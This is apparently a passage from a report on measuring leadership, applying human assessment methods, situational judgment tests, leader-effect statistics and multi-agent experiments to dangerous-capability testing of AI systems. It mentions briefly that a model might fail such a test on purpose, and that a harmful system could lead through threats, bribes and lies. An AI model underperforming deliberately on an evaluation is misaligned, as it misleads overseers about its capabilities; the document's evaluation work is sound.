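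King's College London's *Helping to make HR evaluations clearer and more meaningful for employees* (2025) reports an average reliability of 0.38 for scores on dimensions, such as planning, and 0.91 for scores on exercises, such as the in-basket, from a study of 2,917 UK police candidates. The gap probably depends in part on what counts as error. A candidate's special talent for in-baskets counts as error when the aim is to measure planning in all situations, but not when the aim is to measure in-basket performance.

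Dewberry makes a strong case about assessment centers as employers run them, but he treats the matter as closed, which goes further than the evidence. He helped write two of the four studies. In all four, assessors rated several dimensions from the same performance, so the studies don't rule out that a different kind of test could measure planning. Hoffman and colleagues grouped narrow dimensions into a few broad ones and found, in four sets of ratings, that the broad ones helped predict managers' effectiveness beyond what exercises and general performance predicted. Dewberry replies that their statistical method cannot fully separate dimensions from other sources of variation. The journal issue with his article also included a paper by Nottingham and Rupp proposing a new dimension, inclusive leadership.

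All four studies found a general factor, which accounted for between a third and a half of the variation. Some people do better across the exercises, for reasons that may include intelligence and personality. The evidence therefore supports an overall score for how well someone handles management tasks, and separate scores for particular tasks, much better than it supports a profile of leadership skills.

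### Designing tests for AI systems

Suppose testers have a language model run one simulated reopening of a flooded store, and a grader rates it out of 10 on each of the four components of leadership. If models behave like human candidates, the four ratings will mostly reflect how well the model did overall in that simulation. Testers should not report a "goal-setting score" from this one simulation, because it would be a poor guide to how the model sets goals in other situations.

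Testers still have a good reason to look for separate abilities, because a system with a low overall score could have one dangerous strength. But they first have to show that the abilities are separate. They would need to test many models in many scenarios and score every component in each one. If the abilities are separate, goal-setting scores from different scenarios should correlate more strongly with each other than with role-assignment scores from the same scenario. Scoring each component by its own result, for instance by asking each group member separately what the group's goal is, would keep a grader's general impression from influencing all four scores. It would not remove the exercise effect if the models really do behave differently in each scenario.

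Even an overall score requires many scenarios. If G is the variance due to general ability and E is the variance due to a candidate's special strengths and weaknesses in a single scenario, then, leaving out random error,

share of the variation due to general ability = G ÷ (G + E/n),

where n is the number of different scenarios. If E is three times as large as G, the share is 25 percent with one scenario, 50 percent with three and 80 percent with twelve. These proportions are plausible for people, since general performance and exercises had equal shares in the police data, where each candidate did between two and four exercises.

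Testers can run a model on the same scenario a thousand times, which no employer can do with a candidate. This nearly eliminates luck from the score, but it doesn't reduce E's effect on the score, because n counts only different scenarios. A thousand runs of one in-basket exercise precisely measure only how well the model does on that exercise.

Lance's advice to score tasks first suits AI systems well, because other testers can check a result like "Reopened the store on time in 14 of 20 attempts, despite a supplier who broke his promises" but not a rating like "adaptability: 7 out of 10". The drawback, as Dewberry concedes, is that task scores don't generalize to other work as dimension scores were supposed to, so testers have to choose the tasks carefully. Employers do this through a job analysis. For a safety case, testers can use a risk model that describes what the leader of a harmful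 project would have to get done.

A safety case also needs a different summary of the results. Employers average over exercises because they want to know how a manager will usually perform. Sackett and colleagues distinguish this typical performance from maximum performance, which is what someone can do when making every effort, as when a soldier repairs a radio while an examiner watches. An argument that a model is unable to lead is about its maximum performance. If the model fails to lead in nine scenarios and succeeds in the tenth, the average looks reassuring, but the developer can no longer claim inability. The developer has to find out what was different about the tenth scenario and whether the same conditions could occur in a harmful project.

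### Where AI systems differ from job candidates

The finding that dimensions hardly matter comes from studies of people and may not hold for language models. A model might write good plans but lose its followers' commitment in every scenario, because its training included a lot of planning and little about keeping people committed. Testing this could be harder than it was for people, because the UK police study had 2,917 candidates, whereas testers may have only a few dozen models to compare, many of them closely related. A thousand runs of one model still count as one candidate. Testers could create more candidates by giving a model different instructions, but nobody knows whether such variants differ the way people do.

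AI testers can avoid range restriction. A supermarket chain will not put its worst candidates in charge of stores, but testers can let the lowest-scoring model lead as many practice teams as the highest-scoring one. They can then calculate the correlation between test scores and results across the full range of scores, without relying on a disputed correction.

Choosing which results to check the test against is harder. AT&T could follow its managers for years, but a model has no career, and its developer may replace it within months. The closest substitute is to have the model lead teams through projects that last for weeks and see whether the test predicted how much the teams achieved. This would improve on employers' methods in one respect, because testers could measure the teams' output directly instead of relying on a supervisor's rating, which has a reliability of 0.46. But the projects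 would have to be harmless, so even a test that predicted their results very well would justify claims about a harmful project only if that project made similar demands on a leader.

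## Situational judgment tests given to language models

Assessment centers are expensive because trained observers have to watch every candidate. A situational judgment test is a cheaper way to test similar skills. It describes a work situation and asks the candidate to choose or rate possible responses, and a computer can score the answers. Most of these tests are in writing, so a language model can take the same test as a human applicant. In the best-known comparisons, models did about as well as people or better, but it is much less clear that a good score means a model could lead a group.

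### How testers build the test

Designers start from critical incidents, real events at work that somebody handled clearly well or badly. They shorten the description of each incident and end it at the moment of decision. Experts then suggest responses and judge how effective each would be. Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues review a cheaper version in *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests*, which skips this step because candidates rate the behavior in the incident itself.

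The experts' judgments usually become the answer key. *The Internal Structure of Situational Judgment Tests Reflects Candidate Main Effects* mentions two other sources, a theory of good behavior and data on which answers correlate with good performance. The tests need a key because several responses are often defensible. For example, the National Research Council's *Situations and Situational Judgment Tests* (2015) reprints a military item in which a squad leader's tired soldiers want to sleep without putting up the tent, although it may rain. The leader could promise light duty to the first four volunteers, make everyone sleep without a tent, tell the squad to put the tent up together, or sympathize but insist that they put it up.

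Designers can also choose between asking "What should you do?" to test knowledge and "What would you do?" to learn about habits. According to a 2007 meta-analysis led by Michael McDaniel, which the National Research Council summarizes, "should" answers had a correlation of 0.32 with cognitive ability and only 0.10 to 0.20 with personality traits. "Would" answers had a correlation of 0.17 with cognitive ability and 0.30 to 0.33 with traits such as conscientiousness. But *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity* (2009) found that when the stakes were high, the wording made no important difference to average scores or to how well scores predicted performance. Applicants who badly want a place may answer both questions with what they think they should do.

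### One leadership item, scored two ways

Suppose the manager of the flooded supermarket has nine days left to reopen it. The crew installing the freezers works for an outside contractor and has missed two deadlines. Two other crews can't start until the freezers are in, and nobody has asked what is causing the delay. What should the manager do?

The table shows four possible responses, with invented ratings from 1 to 5 of their effectiveness by a panel of experts and by two candidates, Ana and Ben.

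| Response | Experts' average | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the crew's foreman in private what is wrong, and agree on a new date | 4.2 | 5 | 3 |
| Rearrange the other crews' work so that fewer people have to wait | 3.4 | 2 | 4 |
| Tell the foreman that another missed deadline will cost his company part of its fee | 2.4 | 4 | 3 |
| Criticize the crew in front of everyone at the morning meeting | 1.6 | 1 | 2 |

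One scoring method uses only the candidate's choices of the best and worst responses. A candidate gets a point for each choice that matches the key, and loses a point for choosing the best response as the worst or the worst as the best. Ana gets 2 points. Ben gets 1, because he agrees with the experts about the worst response but not about the best.

The other method measures how far a candidate's ratings are from the experts':

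distance = sum over all responses of |candidate's rating − experts' average|.

Ana's distance is 0.8 + 1.4 + 1.6 + 0.6, or 4.4. Ben's is 1.2 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4, or 2.8. A smaller distance is better, so Ben now beats Ana, although their answers haven't changed.

A candidate who rated everything 3 without reading the item would have a distance of 3.6 and would also beat Ana. Coaches know this trick. *Toward an Understanding of Situational Judgment Item Validity and Group Differences* (McDaniel, Psotka and colleagues, 2011) describes a scoring adjustment that often removes the advantage of avoiding extreme ratings. Without such an adjustment, a language model could outscore people just because it uses the rating scale differently.

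### What the scores predict for people

Sackett and colleagues estimate an average correlation of 0.26 between situational judgment scores and job performance, whether the test asks what people should do or what they would do. The scores therefore account for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. The correlation differs between settings, and they estimate that it is below 0.13 for "should" tests and below 0.11 for "would" tests in about a tenth of settings. The scores add some information beyond tests of cognitive ability and personality, though the National Research Council describes the gain as often modest.

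It is harder to establish what the tests measure. Christian, Edwards and Bradley (2010), in *Situational Judgment Tests*, describe them as a method that can measure many constructs, and complain that many studies never report which one they measured. In their meta-analysis, tests of interpersonal skills predicted both technical (0.25) and interpersonal (0.21) job performance. *The Internal Structure of Situational Judgment Tests Reflects Candidate Main Effects* argues that scores reflect how good a candidate is overall rather than separate dimensions. A test with "leadership" in its title may therefore mostly measure general good sense about work.

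### Results for language models

In *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots a German test of teamwork. It has 12 situations with four responses each, and candidates pick the best and the worst. The scoring key came from 109 team development consultants with an average of about 16 years' experience. Scores run from −24 to 24. Each chatbot took the test ten times, and the researchers compared the results with those of 276 people who had taken it while applying to become pilots.

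| Test taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
| You.com smart assistant | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 |

Three of the five language models scored significantly higher than the applicants, and the other two did about as well. The applicants were a demanding comparison group, since they were well educated and wanted the job. But the test measures how well someone works as a member of a team, not how well they lead one.

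Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five standard tests. In one item, a colleague has stolen Michael's idea and is being praised for it. Michael can argue with the colleague, talk to his superior, resent the colleague in silence or steal an idea back, and talking to his superior is scored as the best answer. *Could AI understand emotions better than we do?*, a University of Geneva press release about the study, reports that the models answered 82 percent correctly and humans 56 percent. According to the paper's abstract, the models scored 81 percent and the human figure comes from the tests' original validation studies, so the two groups did not take the tests together.

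Developers have since replaced all of these models with more capable ones, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest.

*Can genAI help people managers lead better?* (Stehlík, 2025) tested leadership more directly by giving ChatGPT-5 the Leadership Judgement Indicator, in which candidates rate how adequate different ways of making a decision would be. The test is based on the idea that good leaders switch between giving directions, consulting people, seeking consensus and delegating, depending on the situation. Stehlík thought the model's judgment was neither bad nor exceptional. It may have favored consultation, which is safe and socially desirable, and been poor at recognizing situations that call for shared ownership. He stresses that this was one run of one model on one test, with no special prompting, so the pattern might not recur in another run.

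Some tests of this kind have no right answers. In *Measure what Matters*, Yost, Jain and colleagues (2025) wrote police scenarios, each with six reasonable responses that matched personality traits such as agreeableness or conscientiousness. They told models, mainly the small Gemma-3-4b, to play different types of officer. When a model played an officer who avoids work, it chose the outgoing response much less often. The scenario explained 38.9 percent of the variation in choices, while the type of officer explained 3.8 percent. As in assessment centers, behavior in one scenario would be a poor guide to behavior in other scenarios.

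The largest study from 2026, *Evaluating alignment of behavioral dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and Nezry), tested 25 models on everyday and workplace scenarios rather than leadership in particular. Each scenario had two possible courses of action. The models answered freely, and another model classified each answer as one of the two. For each scenario, ten people from a pool of 550 gave their own preference. When all ten agreed, the large models almost always chose the same action. When fewer than nine of the ten agreed, the large models chose the majority's action only about 80 to 85 percent of the time.

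Some of these disagreements would matter to a leader. The models often favored responses that kept the peace in disputes where people thought it better to stand firm. They also sometimes recommended acting at once where people would have checked the practical details first. A manager with those habits might keep accepting a contractor's excuses, or order freezers without checking that they fit through the door.

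### From a score to an ability

A tester who concludes from a high score that a model can lead is assuming that the answer key is right, that the model has not seen the items before, that its answers don't depend on wording or order, and that it would act on its answers over a long task.

The answer key is only as reliable as the experts or theory behind it. In one of the 12 teamwork situations, no chatbot chose the experts' best response in any of its ten runs, although 59 percent of the pilot applicants did. All five chatbots may share a blind spot, or the experts may have been wrong, and the score can't show which. Mittelstädt and colleagues add that their experts were Western, so a high score may partly reflect Western norms. Employers also want different things from their staff. *You Are Rejected!* (2025), a study of a hiring questionnaire for software engineers, found that models chose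 the traits of a generic "ideal worker" and missed what a particular company needs. A leader who thought of a better response than the experts did would get no credit for it, because the test offers only the listed responses.

A model trained on a test's items and answer key could score well from memory. Mittelstädt and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing a test whose key is available only on request from its designers, although the situations are public. Stehlík used a temporary chat to keep his test out of future training data. But a model can learn how such tests work without having seen the particular test. ChatGPT-4 wrote new emotional intelligence tests that, according to the University of Geneva, were as reliable, clear and realistic as the originals. The advice to talk to people in private before threatening them is common in management books and is enough to answer the freezer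 item.

Testers could check for this by changing the scenario so that the best answer changes. For example, they could add that the manager has already spoken to the foreman twice, that the foreman lied both times, and that another contractor can start tomorrow. A third private talk would then be a poor choice, and a model that still recommends it is probably repeating familiar advice without weighing the facts.

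The evidence on whether models answer consistently across runs is mixed. Mittelstädt and colleagues ran each chatbot ten times and measured agreement between the runs on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Claude scored 0.93 and Gemini 0.75. Gemini and You.com sometimes rated a response the best in one run and the worst in another. The researchers shuffled the order of the situations between runs, but a model could still favor whichever response comes first in the list. Yost and colleagues found that models' choices barely changed between runs. In *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026), models played managers with given moral values, and the link between those values and their decisions varied considerably from run to run.

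Four responses can appear in 24 orders, so testers can try all of them, along with several rewordings, and count an item as correct only if the model chooses the right response every time. A model can also be consistently wrong. Claude was the most consistent of the five chatbots, but in the first situation it failed to identify either the best or the worst response in all ten runs.

The assumption that a model would act on its answers is the hardest to defend. The freezer item supplies the delay, the relevant facts and four possible actions. A real manager would have to notice the delay among hundreds of messages, think of talking to the foreman, find the right words, and remember to check on the new date, none of which the test covers. Mittelstädt and colleagues warn that their results don't show that a model would behave in a socially competent way.

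The scores predict people's job performance because people who know what to do are somewhat more likely to do it. Someone who has learned to calm an angry colleague has usually done it many times. A model can learn the right answer from text without ever carrying it out, so the correlation of 0.26 may not apply to models. To find out, researchers would have to measure both test scores and leader effects in the same models.

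When a model says what it would do in a situation, it is still describing its behavior, and the description may not match what it does. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models often described themselves as low in impulsiveness and then leaned toward the impulsive option in scenarios. Even in the scenarios, the models were only advising a user and did not have to carry out the choice. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (2026) finds that skills in perceiving emotions, reasoning about them and handling a conversation don't reliably go together in models. One of the model graders it considered was good at spotting correct but formulaic replies, which a multiple-choice test can't detect.

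Small errors also accumulate over long tasks. Claude picked the experts' best or second-best response about 95 percent of the time. If a project required 50 such decisions, each with an independent 95 percent chance of being acceptable, the chance that all 50 were acceptable would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. This estimate is too pessimistic for a leader who notices and corrects mistakes, but the test doesn't measure that skill either.

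### Whether a low score is better evidence

A high score is weak evidence of leadership mainly because models that can't lead would often get one too. Suppose a tester thinks a model is as likely as not to be able to lead. Suppose also that 95 percent of models that can lead would pass the test, and so would 80 percent of those that can't. These numbers are invented, but they fit a test that most large models find easy. After a pass, the probability that the model can lead is

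0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) = 54 percent,

which is hardly more than before. After a failure, it is

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.20) = 20 percent.

On these assumptions, a low score is much more informative than a high one, because it is hard to lead people well without being able to recognize that shouting at them in public is a bad idea.

But the calculation depends on assuming that only 5 percent of capable leaders would fail. If 15 percent would, a failure lowers the probability only to 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.20), or 43 percent. A capable model might fail because its instructions gave it a passive role, as with the police officer who avoids work. It might refuse to choose an answer, as some chatbots did until Mittelstädt and colleagues reminded them to pick one best and one worst response. It might also fail on purpose, which developers have to rule out before they use a low score in a safety argument.

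The scoring key is also a problem because it is based on teamwork experts' ratings of what a decent manager should do. In the freezer item, threatening to cut the contractor's fee gets a low rating, but it might get the freezers installed. A system with a harmful goal could lead by threats, bribes and lies, and a test that marks these as wrong would underestimate its ability to lead. Not knowing the best response is also easier to overcome than being unable to carry it out, because a leader can ask a follower for advice.

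Taubenfeld and colleagues found that models with fewer than 25 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, often agreed with a clear human majority at about the rate expected by chance. This gives reason to doubt that such models could lead people well without help. But large models, which are more likely to need a safety case, rarely fail the easiest items, where people are unanimous, so those items provide almost no evidence that these models are unable to lead.

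## Measuring a leader by the team's results

The most direct way to test leadership is to estimate the leader effect, the average amount by which a leader's randomly assigned teams beat what individual skills predict. Economists have done this for human managers. Testers can use the same design for an AI leader, but only on tasks where leadership can make a difference. Recent experiments with teams of AI agents suggest that leadership can't make a difference on many tasks.

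### Estimating a leader effect

Suppose a supermarket chain has an exercise in which a team plans a week of deliveries and gets a score. Every employee first does a similar exercise alone, which measures individual skill. The chain then assigns each manager at random to lead several teams in turn, with different members each time. A simple model of the results is

team score = leader effect + members' task skill + leader's own task skill + noise.

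The method uses the scores of all the teams to estimate how much individual skill normally contributes, and predicts each team's score from the skill of its members. Subtracting the predicted score from the actual score leaves a surplus, which consists of the leader effect and noise. Noise covers everything else, such as a lucky guess or two members who dislike each other.

A surplus from one team is weak evidence of the leader's ability, because it could come from the leader or from how well those particular people got along. If the same leader gets a surplus with several random teams, the leader is more likely to be the cause.

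Suppose one manager's six teams have surpluses of 1.3, −0.2, 0.9, 0.4, −0.5 and 1.1 standard deviations (SD). An SD measures how widely scores vary, and typically about two thirds of scores lie within one SD of the average. Her average surplus is 0.5 SD. This probably overstates her effect, because a manager with a high average is more likely to have had good luck than bad. Statisticians therefore shrink the estimate toward the effect of an average leader, which is zero:

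shrunken estimate = average surplus × V ÷ (V + N/n),

where V is the variance of true leader effects, N is the variance of the noise for a single team, and n is the number of teams. If V is 0.3 and N is 0.6, the factor is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6/6), or 0.75, and the estimate falls from 0.5 to 0.375 SD.

Six teams still leave a lot of uncertainty. If leader effects and noise both follow a bell curve, there is a 95 percent chance that her true effect lies between about −0.16 and 0.91 SD. The upper end of the range matters most for a safety argument. On the same assumptions, the upper end for a model whose six teams had an average surplus of zero would be 0.54 SD, and with 60 teams it would fall to 0.19 SD.

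Shrinkage also requires an estimate of V, which measures how much leaders differ. If testers take V from human managers, the formula could pull an unusually capable model's score too far toward the human average, so they should also report the average surplus before shrinkage.

### Leader effects in people

Weidmann and Deming (2021), in *Team Players*, used this design to study members of teams without a leader. They analyzed 255 people in 343 groups of three. Each person took tests of memory, pattern recognition and optimization alone, then took new versions in up to four randomly formed groups. Some people's groups consistently beat the prediction. A person who was one SD better at this raised a group's performance by 0.13 SD, about 65 percent of the effect of individual skill at the task.

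The size of the effect depends on which skills the researchers correct for. It was 0.244 SD with no correction, 0.175 SD when they corrected for IQ alone, and 0.129 SD when they corrected for skill at the actual tasks. Testers who corrected only for a model's general reasoning scores would probably mistake some of its task skill for leadership.

It is less clear whether the ability carries over to new work. Weidmann and Deming gave 85 of the groups a code-breaking puzzle that they had not used to calculate anyone's effect. Groups with better team players scored higher, but chance alone would produce a relationship at least this strong almost one time in five. Groups with at least one very good team player did significantly better, but that comparison was not planned in advance. These results only weakly support predicting a leader's effect on one project from their effect on another, which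 a safety argument would have to do.

Small effects are also hard to measure in one person. If the noise in a group's result had an SD of 0.5, an invented but plausible figure, the shrinkage factor after four groups would be only 0.21, so nearly four fifths of the variation between people's averages would be luck. Weidmann and Deming acknowledge that their estimates for individuals are noisy, and they focus on how much people differ overall.

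Weidmann and colleagues found that good managers had about twice as much impact on their teams as good workers did. People who nominated themselves as managers did worse than people chosen by lottery, partly because they overestimated their social skills.

*How Do You Identify a Good Manager?* (Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, reports that participants who managed well in the lab were substantially more likely to be promoted at work, according to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers also measured the skills of store managers at a large retailer. A one-SD increase in manager quality was associated with $4.1 million more in annual sales per store, a 25 percent increase. The sales figure is weaker evidence of causation than the lab experiment, because a retailer may give its best managers its most promising stores.

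### Control conditions for an AI leader

To measure how well an AI model leads, testers can have the same followers work under the model, under a human, under a random leader and with no leader. The random leader is a program that sends followers instructions picked at random. The scores in this table are invented.

| Who leads | Average team score | What a comparison with the model's teams measures |
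|---|---|---|
| The model | 64 | – |
| People chosen by lottery | 66 | Whether the model leads better or worse than an average person |
| A random leader | 55 | Whether the content of the model's instructions matters |
| Nobody | 60 | What the group gains from having the model lead it |

Teams led by the model score 2 points lower than teams with an average human leader, but 4 points higher than teams with no leader. Teams with the random leader score 55, which is 5 points lower than teams with no leader, perhaps because followers waste time on bad instructions. If the model's teams had also scored 55, its instructions would have been no better than random ones.

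The lottery matters because self-nominated managers do worse than randomly chosen ones, so a model could beat volunteers without being better than an average leader.

Because human followers remember earlier rounds and improve with practice, testers have to vary the order of the conditions and use a new version of the task each time, as Weidmann and Deming did with their groups. With AI followers, testers can avoid this problem by resetting them to the same state before each leader takes over. AI followers also cost much less, and Weidmann, Xu and Deming have already used them to test human leaders.

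### Separating leadership from the leader's own skill

An AI leader could get an excellent team score by doing the work itself. To detect this, testers also need a condition in which the model works alone.

Estornell, Ton and colleagues (2025) provide data for such a comparison in *How to Train a Leader*. Their leader was Qwen2.5 7B, a small language model, and its followers were three other small models or copies. Each follower answered a question, and the leader combined their answers into one. The followers then revised their answers using the leader's, and the cycle repeated for five rounds. The researchers trained only the leader, rewarding it when its answer was correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

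| Test | Untrained leader, alone | Untrained leader, with team | Trained leader, alone | Trained leader, with team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 73.4 | 73.1 | 75.7 | 78.2 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning problems) | 73.3 | 76.4 | 85.5 | 88.2 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 66.6 | 69.7 | 72.9 | 76.2 |

With the same followers, training the leader raised the team's score by 5.1, 11.8 and 6.5 points. It also raised the leader's score when working alone, by 2.3, 12.2 and 6.3 points, so the higher team scores alone don't show that it became better at leading. On the reasoning and mathematics tests, the team scored about 3 points more than the leader alone, both before and after training. Training clearly increased what the leader gained from its team only on the exam questions, from −0.3 to 2.5 points.

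Estornell and colleagues argue that the leader learned to use its followers, since it scored higher with them than alone. But the untrained leader also scored higher with followers on two of the three tests. A better argument for their view is that each additional point is harder to gain when fewer errors remain, so a steady 3 points may hide some improvement. The leader also did little that a manager would recognize as leading, because it never divided up the work or assigned roles.

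For a safety argument, testers should report both the leader effect and the total. A developer worried about what a system can bring about should care about the whole 88.2 percent, however much of it comes from the leader's own skill. But if a harmful project needs skills the system lacks, only the part that comes from leading will carry over to that project.

### When a leader can matter

A leader's effect on a team's results depends on the team and the task as well as the leader. According to contingency theories of leadership, which date back to the 1960s, no way of leading works in every situation. Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, draws on several of these theories to predict when a leader will help a team of AI agents.

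In their 1978 theory of leadership substitutes, Kerr and Jermier argued that capable followers and clear tasks can make a leader unnecessary. If the fitters at the flooded supermarket have installed a hundred freezers from the same checklist, a brilliant manager and a mediocre one will get the same result. In House's path-goal theory, a leader helps by supplying something the team lacks, so directions add nothing if the fitters would work out the right order by talking to each other. A leader also can't help if nobody on the team could learn to install a freezer. That leaves teams that can succeed only with direction. Kwak calls this the "readiness gap", after Hersey and Blanchard's theory that leaders should adapt to how ready their followers are.

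Kwak's teams each had three agents running the same language model. The agents first answered a question separately, and their majority answer served as the baseline. A controller, which was a program with fixed rules, then directed further rounds of discussion. Kwak wrote controllers for three styles of leadership. The transactional controller accepted answers that met a standard and sent the others back for revision. The transformational controller announced a shared goal and gave each agent a different line of reasoning to explore. The situational controller reopened the discussion when the agents disagreed and otherwise moved toward a decision. All conditions used the same saved first answers, so any difference between conditions arose in the later rounds.

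Three controllers, three models and four kinds of question gave 36 comparisons with the majority vote. Only two showed a statistically reliable gain of at least 5 percentage points. Both involved Llama 4 Scout, the weakest of the three models, on questions about social norms. The vote was right 42.7 percent of the time, the transformational controller 48.3 percent and the situational controller 51.3 percent. Discussion without a controller reached 43.3 percent, and only the situational controller reliably beat that.

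Kwak explains the pattern by splitting the gain over the vote into two parts:

gain = P(vote wrong) × recovery − P(vote right) × breakage.

Recovery is the share of wrong votes that the controller corrects, and breakage is the share of right votes that it spoils. For the situational controller with Llama 4 Scout on social norms, the gain is 0.573 × 0.285 − 0.427 × 0.18, or about 0.086, which matches the measured gain apart from rounding. Across all the models and questions in the main experiment, this controller corrected 14 percent of wrong votes and spoiled 4.1 percent of right ones. At those rates, it corrects more votes than it spoils only if the vote is wrong more than about 23 percent of the time.

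Further tests covered the other situations in which the theories predict that a leader will not help.

| Situation | Questions and model | Wrong votes | Recovery in undirected discussion | Recovery with situational controller | Controller's effect on accuracy, compared with discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team is usually right already | Common-sense sentence puzzles, Gemma 4 | 10% | 20% | 17% | −2.0 points |
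| The team can't find the right answer | Contested moral judgments, Llama 4 Scout | 61% | 2% | 2% | −1.0 points |
| Discussion corrects many errors | Competition mathematics, Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 41% | 28% | −5.6 points |
| The team needs direction | Social norms, Llama 4 Scout | 57% | 4% | 28% | +8.0 points |

The moral judgments came from an online forum whose members were divided. Even an ideal judge from that community would have matched the most popular verdict only about 55 percent of the time, so a leader had little to correct.

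Kwak also tested a controller that picked its actions at random. It corrected 0.9 percent of wrong votes, compared with 13.3 percent for the situational controller and 6.1 percent for undirected discussion on the same questions. The rule for when to intervene therefore mattered, not just the ability to intervene.

These controllers are sets of rules, so their results are better evidence of when leadership can help than of whether a language model can lead. Kwak came closest to testing a model's own leadership in an extra condition, where a language model coordinated the team with messages in its own words. Gemma 4 teams coordinated this way did 5.7 to 8.3 points worse than the vote on all four kinds of question. In the one case where the situational controller had helped, the language model did 6 points worse than that controller.

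The positive result comes from one model on one kind of question. Kwak is cautious about it and calls the readiness gap an "explanatory hypothesis". The teams were small, the discussions were short, and all the agents had the same information. Kwak chose the questions to bring out the different situations, so the study can't show how often real teams need a leader.

Some of the supporting evidence is also weaker than it looks. Across 24 settings, the controller's advantage in recovery had a correlation of 0.79 with its gain over undirected discussion, but some correlation was inevitable because recovery is one of the two components of that gain. Breakage, the other component, can matter just as much. With Llama 4 Scout on one set of deliberately tricky reasoning questions, the controller and undirected discussion had nearly equal recovery, but the controller's accuracy was 6.3 points lower.

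The tasks also limit what we can learn about leadership from the study. Leadership rarely helped, which isn't surprising because each agent answered the same question and could do its part without another's output. There were no roles to assign, no goal to choose and no risk that an agent would quit.

### Longer projects and emergent leaders

In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents much longer tasks, such as writing fast programs for graphics chips or completing mathematical proofs. Most agents worked for 12 hours, and a program scored their attempts. In the standard teams, agents had no manager and shared their findings on a forum. One team of ten did better than the best of ten independent agents on eight of the 12 tasks, so agents can benefit from working together without a leader.

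Wang and colleagues then replaced the forum with a manager, an agent that assigned work to nine others and collected their reports. On all three tasks they report, the managed teams did worse than both the forum teams and independent agents. On one task, finding the source of groundwater pollution from well measurements, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while the average forum team scored 76.5. The researchers attribute the lower scores to a bottleneck, because workers had to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it.

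This is good evidence against that way of organizing a team, but not against leadership in general. The managed teams gained a manager but also lost the forum, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Testers could separate them by adding a manager to a team that keeps its forum. They would also need to try several models as manager, since a poor manager and a task that needs no manager would produce the same result.

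Leaders could also emerge on their own in the forum teams, but they rarely did. Wang and colleagues analyzed 707 runs, each a team's complete attempt at a task. In 149 of them, agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates. One agent gave most of the instructions throughout the run in only five of these 149, all by small teams working on the groundwater task. Typically, the agent who gave the most instructions gave about a third of them.

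The researchers examined one of the five runs in detail. After one agent found a promising set of answers, another took over the planning within minutes. It divided up the search, ruled out some directions for everyone, and gave each teammate a numbered step in a relay. It also settled a disagreement with a test, having said beforehand what the results would mean. The scoring program's records show that teammates carried out their steps. When the leader told one agent to wait, that agent's submission rate fell by more than half, and it spent about 50 minutes mostly idle. The team finished fourth of the ten five-agent teams on this task, so there is no sign that having a leader helped.

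The rarity of such leaders is poor evidence that the model can't lead. The agents' instructions described them as working independently and made posting optional, and nobody asked any of them to organize the others. The runs therefore show the model's typical performance rather than its maximum. The detailed case shows that an agent can get others to follow a plan without formal authority, at least when they all run the same model and want the same high score.

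Many of the groundwater teams also coordinated without a leader, using a simple rule as a substitute for leadership. In 86 percent of them, agents announced which experiment they would run next so that no other agent would duplicate it.

### Interpreting a null result

Suppose a model leads 60 teams and they do no better than teams without a leader. The model may be a poor leader, or the task may be one where no leader could help. Even an excellent leader could get this result if the developer chose easy tasks or followers who already knew what to do.

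To tell these explanations apart, testers need to check whether someone else can lead the same followers to a better result. They could use experienced managers, or a person who knows a good plan in advance and only has to get the team to carry it out. If these leaders don't raise the score either, the task can't measure leadership. If they do and the model doesn't, the result is evidence about the model's leadership, as long as the testers tried hard enough to bring out its best performance.

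Testers can also choose tasks on which a leader is likely to matter. On these tasks, teams without a leader should often fail even though their members have the skills to succeed. The members should depend on each other's work, and no simple rule should be enough to coordinate them. The harmful project that needs five technical skills probably fits, because five specialists who have never met are unlikely to agree on a plan by themselves.

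The spread of leader effects among people is another check. If human leaders all get about the same results on a task, V is close to zero. The shrinkage factor is then also close to zero, so the estimated leader effect will be near zero for any model, however well it leads.

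## Language models as stand-ins for human followers

Estimating a leader effect requires many teams, and human teams are slow and expensive to assemble. Some researchers instead use simulated followers, which are language models playing human team members. People who lead simulated followers well also tend to lead other people well. Nobody knows whether this holds for AI leaders, but a safety argument based on simulated followers would depend on it.

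### Why testers want simulated followers

Language models are attractive as followers mainly because they are cheaper and easier to organize than people. A human team of four can only work when all four are free at the same time, and a single dropout can spoil the result. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with AI Agents*, compared human and simulated followers in one experiment. The version with human followers cost $114 per participant and needed two researchers to supervise it, while the version with simulated followers cost $23 and ran unsupervised. Testers can also reset simulated followers between leaders, even halfway through a project.

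There is also an ethical reason to use language models as followers when the leader is an AI. A danger test has to measure the most a system can get people to do, which could involve lying to them or frightening them. The system might also be an unreleased model without its usual safeguards. An ethics board would have good reason to reject such an experiment with human followers.

### The hidden-profile task

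In a hidden-profile task, a group has all the facts it needs for the right decision, but no single member does. In the classic version, the facts that everyone has favor a wrong answer. *Consilience* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of such tasks, in which human groups talked much more about facts they all had than about facts only one member had. They were also less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members all had all the facts. *Consilience* cites these results as a reason letting everyone speak isn't enough.

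Weidmann and colleagues adapted the task by giving each team of four a leader, who questions three followers and makes the decision. In one of their puzzles, the team has to identify a rare fish. The simplified version below keeps two of the study's clues and adds three invented ones.

| Who has the clue | Clue | Species it rules out |
|---|---|---|
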